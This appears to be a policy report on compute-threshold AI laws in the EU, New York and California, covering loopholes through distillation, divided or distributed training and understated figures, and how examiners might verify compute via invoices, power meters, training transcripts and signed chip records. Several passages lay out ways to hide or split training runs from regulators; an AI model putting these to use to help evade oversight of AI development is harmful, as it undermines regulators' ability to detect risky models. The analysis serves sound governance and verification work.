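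When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, OpenAI had recently released o1, a model built to use more compute for reasoning before it answers. Such models have since become common. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that the extra training they need can be very small relative to the improvement it brings, and argues that any measure of a model's performance should include inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. The EU counts the compute a model uses to generate private training data, but not the compute it uses to answer customers.

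Counting inference compute toward the threshold would be difficult because, unlike training compute, it varies by request, and customers can often choose how much to use after the model's release. If the weights are public, the developer may never know how much compute other people use.

### An internal model with a distilled product

Suppose a company with several billion dollars in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and never releases it. The model uses 500 billion parameters for each token and generates 3 trillion tokens of private training text. The company then trains a second model with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including that text, and sells access to it in Europe and the United States. Pistillo and Villalobos call an unreleased model used this way "incognito".

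Under the EU rules, training the student takes 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the private text adds 2 × (500 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12), or 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP is below the EU threshold because it excludes the compute used to train the parent model in distillation.

The method of distillation could change that result. In one common form, the student learns to imitate the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token throughout the training text. The teacher must then process all 15 trillion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the threshold by itself. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but not the compute used to run it, so its general rule on compute that contributes to a model's capabilities should apply. A checker should ask which distillation method the developer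 used and how much text the teacher processed or generated.

The teacher model is far above the threshold, but the company has duties for it only if the company has placed it on the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, this includes internal use in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission could argue that the company couldn't have made its product without the teacher. The company could reply that training a student model is development work, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company also kept using the teacher to serve customers, for example to check the student's answers.

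The argument that teacher and student share one lifecycle is weaker here, because the Commission says a lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run, and this student had its own. The argument fits better when the student starts from some of the teacher's weights.

The EU's stricter duties could still apply to the student, because under Article 51 a model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models has systemic risk whatever its compute. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. For now, however, a company has to give notice only when its model exceeds the compute threshold or results from a large enough modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The company could therefore owe the stricter duties for the student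 without having to notify anyone.

New York's law treats the company differently. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the amended RAISE Act, a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, whether or not they release it. The company is a large frontier developer because of the teacher, so it has all the heavier duties, and its safety framework and risk summaries must cover the teacher's internal use. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report about the student, the product the public can use, because the student is not a frontier model.

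Even this coverage depends on whether someone develops, deploys or operates the teacher at least partly in New York. Selling the student there isn't enough. If the company trained the teacher in Texas and nobody in New York works on it or uses it, the company could argue that the act doesn't apply. That argument might fail if a few engineers worked on the teacher from a New York office. As Cooley notes, California's law has no express territorial limit, although California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state.

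New York's first version would have covered the student as well. At 40 percent utilisation and two dollars per chip-hour, the student's run would have cost about $6 million, above the old clause's $5 million minimum. The company could still have argued that the student lacked the "similar or equivalent capabilities" required by the definition of distillation reproduced in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in the AGORA archive of AI laws.

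Another limit of the old clause was that its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. A company that distilled a competitor's model for $6 million, and had trained nothing else, would have been exempt. When the legislature removed the clause, it mainly gave up coverage of the smaller models that leading developers distil from their own large ones.

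### Dividing the training between two companies

The Commission's one-third test for companies that modify someone else's model limits how much compute two companies can put into a model while both stay below the thresholds. If one company trains a model with just under 10^25 FLOP and another adds just under a third as much, the finished model has taken about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP and neither company exceeds a numerical limit. If the second company adds more than a third, it becomes a provider and has to count the training behind the weights it received, which puts its total over the threshold.

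A third company could then modify the model again. If each company compares the compute it adds only with the compute used to train the model it received, the total could reach almost 1.78 × 10^25 FLOP before any company crosses a threshold. The guidelines don't cover modifications made by several companies in turn.

This works only if the companies are independent. The guidelines treat work done on the original provider's behalf as that provider's own, and suggest looking at who controls the weights. If the first company pays the second to finish the model and then sells it, the first company is the provider of the finished model. Orrick notes that the one-third test is only an "indicative criterion", so the Commission could still hold the second company responsible for a smaller addition that changed the model significantly.

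The second company can't gain by not knowing how much compute the original model used. If it can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed limit instead. The Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP, and the limit for modifying a model without systemic risk is a third of that amount. A modification using 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP would therefore make the company a provider. If the first company refuses to share its figure, the second is more likely to have duties, although it would then have to work out its cumulative total without that figure.

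New York has no one-third rule, and its wording leaves a larger gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and an unrelated company trains it further with 0.3 × 10^26. The act's count for a frontier model includes "the original training run" without specifying who must have carried it out, so the finished model, at 1.2 × 10^26, appears to be a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and neither company has used 10^26. Read literally, the act allows a frontier model to exist without a frontier developer. Two independent companies could each stay just below the threshold and together produce a model with almost 2 × 10^26 operations.

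The state could answer that the second company trained a frontier model and should be responsible for all the compute behind it. This reading would fit the act's purpose, but it gives little meaning to the words about what the person has used. Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to assess whether the law covers them. Until a court interprets the definition, a cautious company would count all the compute.

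The state has a better argument if the companies planned to divide the training. The act defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that agreed to split the training could together be one frontier developer. The definition of affiliates is less useful, because the act combines affiliates' revenue but not expressly their compute. Even for two subsidiaries of the same parent, the state would have to show that they acted together. Contracts, shared staff and a transfer of weights on a schedule agreed before training would all be evidence.

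Under the first version of the act, if a developer transferred a finished model and gave up all its intellectual property rights, the recipient also took over the developer's duties. The amended text has no such clause.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Sandra Wachter, in a 2024 article on the EU AI Act, objects that a threshold encourages providers to design models that fall below it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes the broader criticism that AI security policy has defined the frontier by inputs such as training compute and chip performance instead of by the effects people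 observe when they use AI systems.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter that identifies models for closer examination. They don't think a threshold should decide by itself which safety measures a developer must take. They also favor compute because outsiders can in principle verify it, but accept that regulators will need to update the thresholds and add other measures.

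Hooker and Wachter's examples don't refute this defence, since any filter will misclassify some models. If it includes a harmless model, the developer has some extra paperwork. Missing a dangerous one is more serious, and distillation and heavy inference make that more likely. The defence therefore depends on whether regulators have another way to regulate a model that the filter misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate models by their capabilities, but New York's act gives DIGIT no such power. From 2028 the office must report annually and can recommend changes to the act, but only the legislature can make them.

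California officials know that a compute threshold may miss risky models. When Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, he asked in his veto message whether a law should regulate models based on their cost and computation or on their actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

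The European Commission may revise its compute threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note seen by the news service MLex listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission raises the threshold without setting clearer criteria for the models below it, distilled models will be easier to miss.

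The avoidance methods matter most to developers near a threshold. The table applies the estimated savings to two training runs, one far above New York's threshold of 10^26 operations and one slightly above it. It excludes the compute used to train or run a teacher model.

| Method and estimated saving | Run of 5 × 10^26 falls to | Run of 1.2 × 10^26 falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Model expansion, 20 percent | 4.0 × 10^26 | 0.96 × 10^26 |
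| Model expansion, 76 percent | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.29 × 10^26 |
| Distillation, 60 percent | 2.0 × 10^26 | 0.48 × 10^26 |
| Distillation, 90 percent | 0.5 × 10^26 | 0.12 × 10^26 |
| Heavier inference, 99 percent | 0.05 × 10^26 | 0.012 × 10^26 |

Even the smallest saving takes the second run below New York's threshold. The first run falls below it only with the most optimistic estimate for distillation or with answers that each take much more compute. Distillation alone leaves both runs above the EU threshold of 10^25.

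A leading developer also has little reason to use a more efficient method to reduce its compute. It competes on model quality, so it will probably train a better model with the same compute instead. If it distils its own large model, New York's definition still covers the developer because of the teacher model. For leading developers, the likelier gap is the one in the internal-model example, where the law covers the company but requires little information about the product.

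In New York, the incentive for a company near 10^26 operations to stay below that threshold depends on revenue. A start-up that sells little would escape only the basic duties. A subsidiary of a large technology group gains more because its group's revenue already exceeds $500 million, so a single run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations would bring all of a large developer's duties at once.

In the EU, the stricter duties don't depend on revenue. Many more companies can also afford to train a model near the threshold, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the same prices.

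## Checking the figure for a declared training run

Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations but declares 0.9 × 10^26 when an examiner asks. The examiner knows that the run took place and has the company's calculation, but can't tell from these whether the numbers are true. A 25 percent understatement is small by the standards of verification research, yet it puts the company below the threshold in California and New York. The examiner can compare the company's numbers with one another, then with other firms' records, and then with the saved history of the training. Future chips may also be able to sign a record of their own work.

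### Comparing the two counts

The easiest test is to calculate the total by both the architecture method and the hardware method and compare the results. The examiner needs the active parameter count, the training token count, the chip-hours and the number format.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024) published all of these in its technical report on the V3 model. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reports that pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. That is 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second.

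*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the H100's 16-bit peak as close to 10^15 operations per second. If the H800 has the same peak, DeepSeek's utilisation was about 34 percent. Language-model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 percent, so the two published figures are compatible. 2,048 chips would need 54 days to supply the reported chip-hours, which is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months.

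The result depends on the number format. DeepSeek trained partly in 8-bit numbers, and its utilisation was only 17 percent of the chip's 8-bit peak. An examiner who combined the 8-bit peak with the 50 percent utilisation in the Commission's worked examples would get 9.6 × 10^24 operations, almost three times the architecture figure and just below the EU threshold.

Agreement between the methods doesn't prove either figure is true, because the developer reports both the token count and the chip-hours. If it halved both, the implied utilisation would stay the same. The comparison also wouldn't expose work left out of both counts. DeepSeek says its chip-hours exclude earlier research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs that change one component to measure its effect. It also says it distilled reasoning ability from one of its R1 models during post-training, a stage for which it lists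 only 5,000 chip-hours. An examiner applying the EU rules would ask whether those hours include generating the R1 model's outputs.

This test works today, but it mainly catches mistakes and careless lies. Erben and colleagues report that honest estimates by the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, and they would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. The company in the example would be far inside those limits if it declared its true chip-hours and 0.9 × 10^26 operations, which imply a utilisation of 30 percent instead of the true 40. It could declare as little as 0.6 × 10^26 operations before the implied utilisation fell to 20 percent, the bottom of the usual range.

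An examiner can narrow the range by asking what utilisation the company expected. Developers usually run small experiments before a large training run and measure how fast the chips process tokens. Erben and colleagues recommend that an EU notification include the expected utilisation for each stage, the number format and the assumed rate of hardware failures. A company that planned for 40 percent and later declares 30 would have to explain the difference. Hardware failures are unlikely to account for it, because Meta's Llama 3 training had a chip failure about every three hours and this lowered utilisation by an estimated 1 percent.

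The architecture formula is less open to dispute. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while a detailed calculation that includes attention (relating tokens to one another) gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about whether the developer has reported the true number of tokens and included every stage of training.

### Invoices, chip purchases and electricity

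A company can adjust its own calculation more easily than records that its suppliers also hold. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, a chip vendor knows how many it sold, and a utility knows how much electricity a site used. A training run on 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40 percent utilisation, reaches 10^26 operations in about 58 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run uses about 97 gigawatt-hours.

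On the same cluster, the company's declared and actual totals would leave these records:

| | Declared 0.9 × 10^26 | Actual 1.2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 52 days | 69 days |
| Chip-hours | 62.5 million | 83.3 million |
| Rent at two dollars per chip-hour | $125 million | $167 million |
| Electricity | 88 gigawatt-hours | 117 gigawatt-hours |

If the company under-reported the length of the run, the cloud provider's invoices would show $42 million of computing that it had not declared. But if it declared the true chip-hours and claimed 30 percent utilisation, the invoices would match its declaration. Invoices record the number and type of chips and the rental period, but not how efficiently the chips worked. The 83.3 million chip-hours therefore establish only an upper limit of 3.0 × 10^26 operations, the total if every chip ran at full speed.

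The company could also admit to the extra hours but claim it spent them on something else, such as excluded research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to test that claim, called compute accounting. The operator shows what its chips were doing, partly by repeating samples of the work, and adds up the verified uses. If the total is close to the chips' full capacity, little is left for undisclosed training. The paper rates the method as moderately feasible within a year.

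An honest declaration may still differ from the number of operations the chips performed. In the paper's example, a developer declares 10^25 operations although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because the EU count excludes recomputation. But repeating the entire forward pass adds only a third to the work, so recomputation can't explain all of a 50 percent gap, and an examiner should ask about the rest.

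Chip purchases are most useful when a company owns its data centre and has no cloud invoices. They can also support a company's claim that its figure is low. At 40 percent utilisation, a company needs about 8,000 chips of this speed to reach 10^26 operations within a year. If it has bought or rented only 2,000, its claim to be below the threshold is credible, provided the examiner has found all its suppliers.

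Cloud providers already collect the data for billing, so their records are available now. Erben and colleagues point out three limits: the developer and the provider may be the same company or close partners, a developer can divide its work among several providers, and about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest letting developers volunteer their providers' records as proof of compliance. Honest companies near a threshold would have a good reason to do so, and an examiner could concentrate on those that refused.

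Electricity is a weaker measure of the number of operations than the table suggests. EU developers must document their models' known or estimated energy use, so the AI Office can compare it with the declared compute. But the conversion depends on the energy needed for each operation, which varies with the number format, the values that the chip multiplies and its voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, express the relationship in a form equivalent to:

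E = r × C + E₀

The total energy used is E = rC + E₀, where C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation and E₀ is the energy used for everything else, including cooling. An outside meter measures only E, so the same reading is compatible with many values of C. The largest number of hidden operations compatible with a reading is the unexplained energy divided by the lowest possible energy per operation.

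Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times the machine's peak capacity for the declared number format, a figure that can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. In a test schedule designed to defeat the meter, the hidden work was at least 0.41 times that capacity. When they assumed the strongest set of extra checks, including re-running the declared work under the same conditions, the limit on hidden work fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

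In the company's case, 50,000 chips could have performed 3.0 × 10^26 operations in 69 days. The missing 0.3 × 10^26 operations are a tenth of that. If newer chips behave like the A100, only a limit close to 0.059 would expose the gap. An electricity bill alone would not be enough to reveal it.

An examiner also cannot tell from an electricity bill whether chips were training a model or serving customers. A meter that takes more frequent readings might help, because chips in training compute and then pause to exchange results about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method for finding this pattern in a site's power supply. With a meter that took at least two readings per second, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. Against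 the strongest concealment tested, it detected at least 87 percent of runs over a day. In small-scale training, that concealment required 93 to 267 percent more compute.

If that penalty held for large models, hiding the company's run would cost at least another $155 million, probably more than complying with the law would. But the power readings came from a simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector. For a declared run, the method would mainly confirm when training began and ended. The examiner would still need another way to establish how much work the chips did in that time.

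### Re-running samples of the training

An examiner needs the model's training history to find out what the chips did. Developers already save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, so that they can resume training after a failure. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that they also keep the settings, the random seeds and the training data in the order they used it. He calls the whole record a training transcript.

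The examiner chooses two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one, trains it on the data listed in the transcript and compares the result with the later one. The two won't match exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore measure the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved:

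error = ‖W′ − W₁‖ ÷ ½(‖W′ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

W₀ is the earlier checkpoint, W₁ is the later one as reported, and W′ is the examiner's own result. The double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. A small error supports the transcript, and a large one suggests that the developer did something between the checkpoints other than what the transcript describes.

If the sampled segments match and the model started from random weights, the examiner can count the training steps and tokens in the transcript instead of relying on the company's summary. The random start matters because a developer could otherwise begin the transcript with a partly trained model. Choi and colleagues would prevent this by deriving the initial weights and the order of the data from a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, so that changing any of the data would change both. A developer has to adopt this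 method before training.

The company's understatement most resembles hiding extra training during the run. Choi and colleagues tested this kind of concealment on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, by adding undeclared data to one of the run's 18 segments. They added either 50 percent more of the same kind of text or 5 percent of a different kind. The test that used the least compute, which checks whether the model has briefly memorised the text it has just seen, found neither addition, because an examiner can't test for undisclosed text. Re-running the segment revealed both.

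The company's actual run is a third larger than its declared one. If it spread the extra work evenly, almost any segment the examiner re-ran should show it. If it put all the extra work in a tenth of the segments, an examiner who re-ran 22 segments at random would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. Large additions also make the weights change by an unusual amount between checkpoints, so the examiner knows where to look. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition in a few segments, but that would matter only to a company already very close to the threshold.

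Their low-compute tests use about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training, and re-running segments adds to that. For a run of 10^26 operations, repeating just 1 percent would take a thousand chips about 29 days and cost $1.4 million at two dollars per chip-hour. The examiner would also need access to the developer's data, code and weights. To protect them, Shavit proposes using a cluster with no outside connection that both sides trust. The developer would first hand over only fingerprints of its files, then load the files onto the cluster for the test.

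These experiments are much smaller than a frontier training run. The GPT-2 run took roughly 6.5 × 10^18 operations, about 15 million times fewer than 10^26. The method for fixing the order of the data also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it goes. Re-running a training step confirms how the weights changed but doesn't show how much compute went into generating the data. If the developer used the missing 0.3 × 10^26 operations to generate private synthetic data, which the EU count includes, every segment could still match. The examiner would need separate logs from the model that generated the data.

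*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) concludes that developers had no mechanism for proving how much compute they had put into a model. It notes that other researchers had forged proofs under earlier schemes using little compute, and that Choi and colleagues had tested their protocol against only one form of deception at a time. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) deals with the rounding problem by having the developer supply extra information that lets an auditor reproduce the training on different hardware. If their results differ, the developer and auditor repeatedly halve the disputed interval until they find the step where the difference began, which takes about 20 comparisons for a run of a million steps.

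*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, instead of the weights. The researchers first measure how much honest runs differ across ten GPUs, then reject any larger difference. Their method caught every deception they tested, while three earlier methods, including the memorisation test by Choi and colleagues, each failed in at least one setting. The checks added 14.3 percent to the compute needed for training and wrongly rejected at most 1.1 percent of intervals of honest training.

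These are the best results so far, but Su and colleagues designed their method for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model and fears that the company will do less work than promised. The customer chooses the starting model, data and settings in advance. A regulator doesn't control any of those choices, and worries instead that the developer did more work than it declared. Checking would also take a lot of compute, since 14.3 percent of a run of 10^26 operations is more than the EU threshold. Examiners could already ask to re-run a few segments, but nobody has shown that they could verify a frontier model's total this way.

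### Records signed by the hardware

A chip can sign a record with a secret key installed at the factory. The signature shows that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software saves a fingerprint, at random moments, of the weights that are in the chip's memory. An examiner who later inspects the chip asks the developer for a training transcript that produces matching weights. The developer can't prepare for a fingerprint because it doesn't know when the chip will save one.

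Examiners could inspect a small sample of chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each of which takes a snapshot every ten days on average. Shavit calculates that inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations within a month of its end. However, a snapshot taken before the run crosses the legal limit doesn't prove that the run crossed it. He therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, which excludes the company's 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Examiners could compensate by sampling as if the limit were half as high, but they would have to inspect about twice as many chips.

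Existing chips have some of the necessary features. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's H100 has keys fixed at manufacture, accepts only signed firmware and can sign statements about its own state. The paper adds that the protected mode behind these statements doesn't yet cover work spread across many chips, which includes all frontier training. The H100 also counts the operations it performs, but Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and anyone who controls the firmware may be able to interfere with them. If the developer cooperates, the counters could still provide the independent utilisation figure that is missing from invoices.

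Engineers have proposed tamper-resistant meters for future chips. In one design, 10,000 small security circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Another puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Neither exists as a working product. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, they would reach that point in 2032 at the earliest, and many older chips would still be in use.

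Even a perfect meter would count operations that the law excludes, such as recomputation, safety tests and failed experiments. Its total would give the examiner a reliable upper limit, but the developer would still have to show how much of it belonged to the declared model.

### The six-layer framework and the feasibility taxonomy

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organises these and other methods into six "layers of verification". The framework is meant for rival states, which may devote great resources to deceiving each other. It separates checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing, and each layer is meant to provide evidence on both even if the others fail. The table shows how the layers would apply to a declared run.

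| Layer | What it would contribute | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs that the chips themselves record and protect | Needs more research and secure hardware |
| Network taps | A comparison of the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs more research, and new hardware for the strongest versions |
| Analog sensors | Physical measurements to compare with re-run samples of the declared work | Needs better sensors, models and trusted clusters |
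| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know the true figure | Available with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between different accounts | Available with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Evidence that the developer didn't supply | States already have the capability |

The layers that need no new technology depend on people. Baker and colleagues say it's unclear how well these layers work, because that depends on how many employees know the truth, how loyal those employees are and how well they can lie. Baker and colleagues also expect that determined operators could circumvent the technical layers until researchers solve the problems the paper lists.

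A regulator can check a company more easily than one state can check another. The regulator can require records in advance and punish a refusal, and a company can't usually get a government's hackers to forge evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes a similar distinction between commercial, non-state and state adversaries. It argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident, because preventing all tampering is unrealistic.

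The paper, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud billing records, physical inspection and rough power monitoring are in the top category. Chip meters, proofs of training and signed records secure enough for regulation still need research and development. The ratings come from published literature, and a mechanism in the top category may still be too imprecise for a particular purpose. For example, showing that a site is running a large cluster requires much less precise power monitoring than settling a dispute over 25 percent of a training run.

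The taxonomy also finds that the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary arrangements all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical mechanism to verify them. It doesn't assess the laws in California and New York, where there is no routinely reported figure to verify.

### Estimates by outsiders

Researchers outside a company can estimate its training compute without access to its records. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains a database of models and their training compute. Erben and colleagues used the database to compare the two counting methods for models whose developers had published the necessary details, and found that they gave similar results. For a closed model, an outsider has to guess several of the inputs.

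The size of the cluster is often the easiest figure to find. Erben and colleagues say that xAI's Memphis site reached 100,000 H100 chips in July 2024, and that training a leading model usually takes two to four months. An outsider who knows only that a company used between half and all of such a cluster for that long, and who assumes the usual 20 to 60 percent utilisation, would estimate about 0.5 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 operations. Training in 8-bit numbers could double the upper figure.

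That range is wide, but it is still useful in the EU because even its lowest value is five times the EU threshold. It can't settle whether the developer owes duties in New York. For example, an outside estimate could justify an inquiry into a company that claimed only 10^24 operations, but the figure of 0.9 × 10^26 that the company declared would fall well within the range.

An examiner can also use scaling laws to estimate from a model's test results how much compute it probably needed. Erben and colleagues suggest using this method for spot checks on models that developers place well below the threshold. It requires no confidential information and works on closed models. But it will overestimate the compute used for a model trained by distillation or with better methods, so an estimate well above the declared figure is a reason to ask for records, not proof of a false declaration.

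Better estimates depend on what developers publish, and few publish much. Erben and colleagues wrote that developers seldom reported training compute in 2025, and found that those who did rarely explained how they had calculated it. Meta had disclosed how many chips it used for Llama 3.1, but the figure of about 25,000 chips for OpenAI's GPT-4 came from outside reporting. Erben and colleagues named DeepSeek as the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

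## Finding computing that was never declared

Checks on a declared run all start from something the developer supplied, such as a compute figure or a set of checkpoints. If a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and files nothing, the examiner has no figure to test and may not know which building to visit. The examiner then has to look for the chips, the payments for them or the electricity they use.

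### How a run stays off the record

The cheapest way for a company to hide training is to tell regulators that a data centre serves customers and train a model there anyway, which needs no hidden hardware. Kimpson and colleagues' power meter missed some well-disguised runs when they tested it on this case. Software can also classify workloads from their power use, network traffic and chip activity. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, such software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise because much of it consists of generating text, as serving customers does.

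A company can also rent chips from several cloud providers under several names. At 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. If the company split these evenly among four providers, each would supply about 17 million, and no provider's records would show a run above the threshold.

Some developers could train in another country that requires no reports. New York's act applies regardless of where a developer has its head office, so training abroad makes a run harder for the state to find but does not necessarily remove the duty to declare it.

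Finally, a developer can divide the work among many small sites. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, which links several clusters, from decentralised training, which relies on computing that a community contributes. They warn that both could encourage "compute structuring", a term that recalls splitting bank deposits to keep each below a reporting limit.

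Splitting or moving a run doesn't reduce the number of operations in it. A developer that knows it used 1.2 × 10^26 operations across a hundred sites and files nothing is therefore concealing the run.

### The reporting line for clusters

Executive Order 14110 required owners to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster a tenth of the size, which did not have to be reported, takes about 290 days.

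The order also set a minimum network speed, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives as 100 gigabits per second. The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have raised it to 300. Ten clusters of 10,000 chips each, joined by slower links, could therefore share a training run without any of them meeting the definition.

A commercial developer would rarely wait 290 days, because a competitor that started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated the longest run worth starting as:

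T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates (1.37, 3 and 3.5 times a year, or 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25 as continuous rates), T is about 4.5 months. Reaching 10^26 operations in that time takes roughly 21,000 chips, with a combined peak of 2.1 × 10^19 operations per second. A reporting threshold of about 2 × 10^19 would therefore have covered any single-site run of that size by a developer trying to keep up with its competitors. The order's threshold was five times higher. A developer willing to fall behind could still stay below the lower threshold by using fewer chips for longer.

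### Training on sites of sixteen chips

A much lower threshold doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because developers can link small sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman models a well-resourced developer under the strictest threshold he found in the literature, 16 H100s or their equivalent. That threshold comes from a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who, like Rahman, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He assumes that each site has an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second with a delay of a tenth of a second, and that the regulator is searching with satellite images, power and water records, internet monitoring and inspections. The developer has up to 740 days, which is what the formula for T gives if a treaty slows progress in AI.

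In a normal data centre, chips exchange results at every training step over links of 400 gigabits per second or more. Rahman's developer instead uses DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps and then sends out the net change in its weights. The sites average their changes, update their copies and repeat. Compression can shrink each update by a factor of about 150. For a model with 160 billion parameters stored in 16 bits, sending one compressed update would take about three minutes, so a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters.

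Training this way wastes some of the work. Rahman estimates the loss as follows:

C_local = C × η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

C_quality = C_local × χ

C is the number of operations that the chips apply to training, and C_local is the compute that would have achieved as much in one data centre. The factor η_H covers the drift between copies of the model while they train separately, which reduces effective compute by 2 to 10 percent. Compression (η_comp) reduces it by another 1 percent. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different data (η_rep, which ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15). The factor η_act applies only if the model is too big for one site and must be split between several. The factor χ accounts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on more data than is efficient.

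The table gives the cheapest arrangements Rahman found. The second column is C, which follows from his other figures.

| Target (C_local) | Operations performed (C) | Sites | Hardware cost | Worth of the finished model (C_quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 8.1 × 10^25 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
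| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 2.5 × 10^26 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that a developer could evade the EU AI Act with $31 million of hardware and California's SB 53 with $3.8 billion. But the laws count the operations a developer uses, including inefficient ones. By that count, the $441 million arrangement uses two and a half times California's threshold, and a little over $100 million of hardware would probably reach it. The developer would also get a poor model for its money. A well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations in a single data centre could match even the model produced by the $3.8 billion arrangement.

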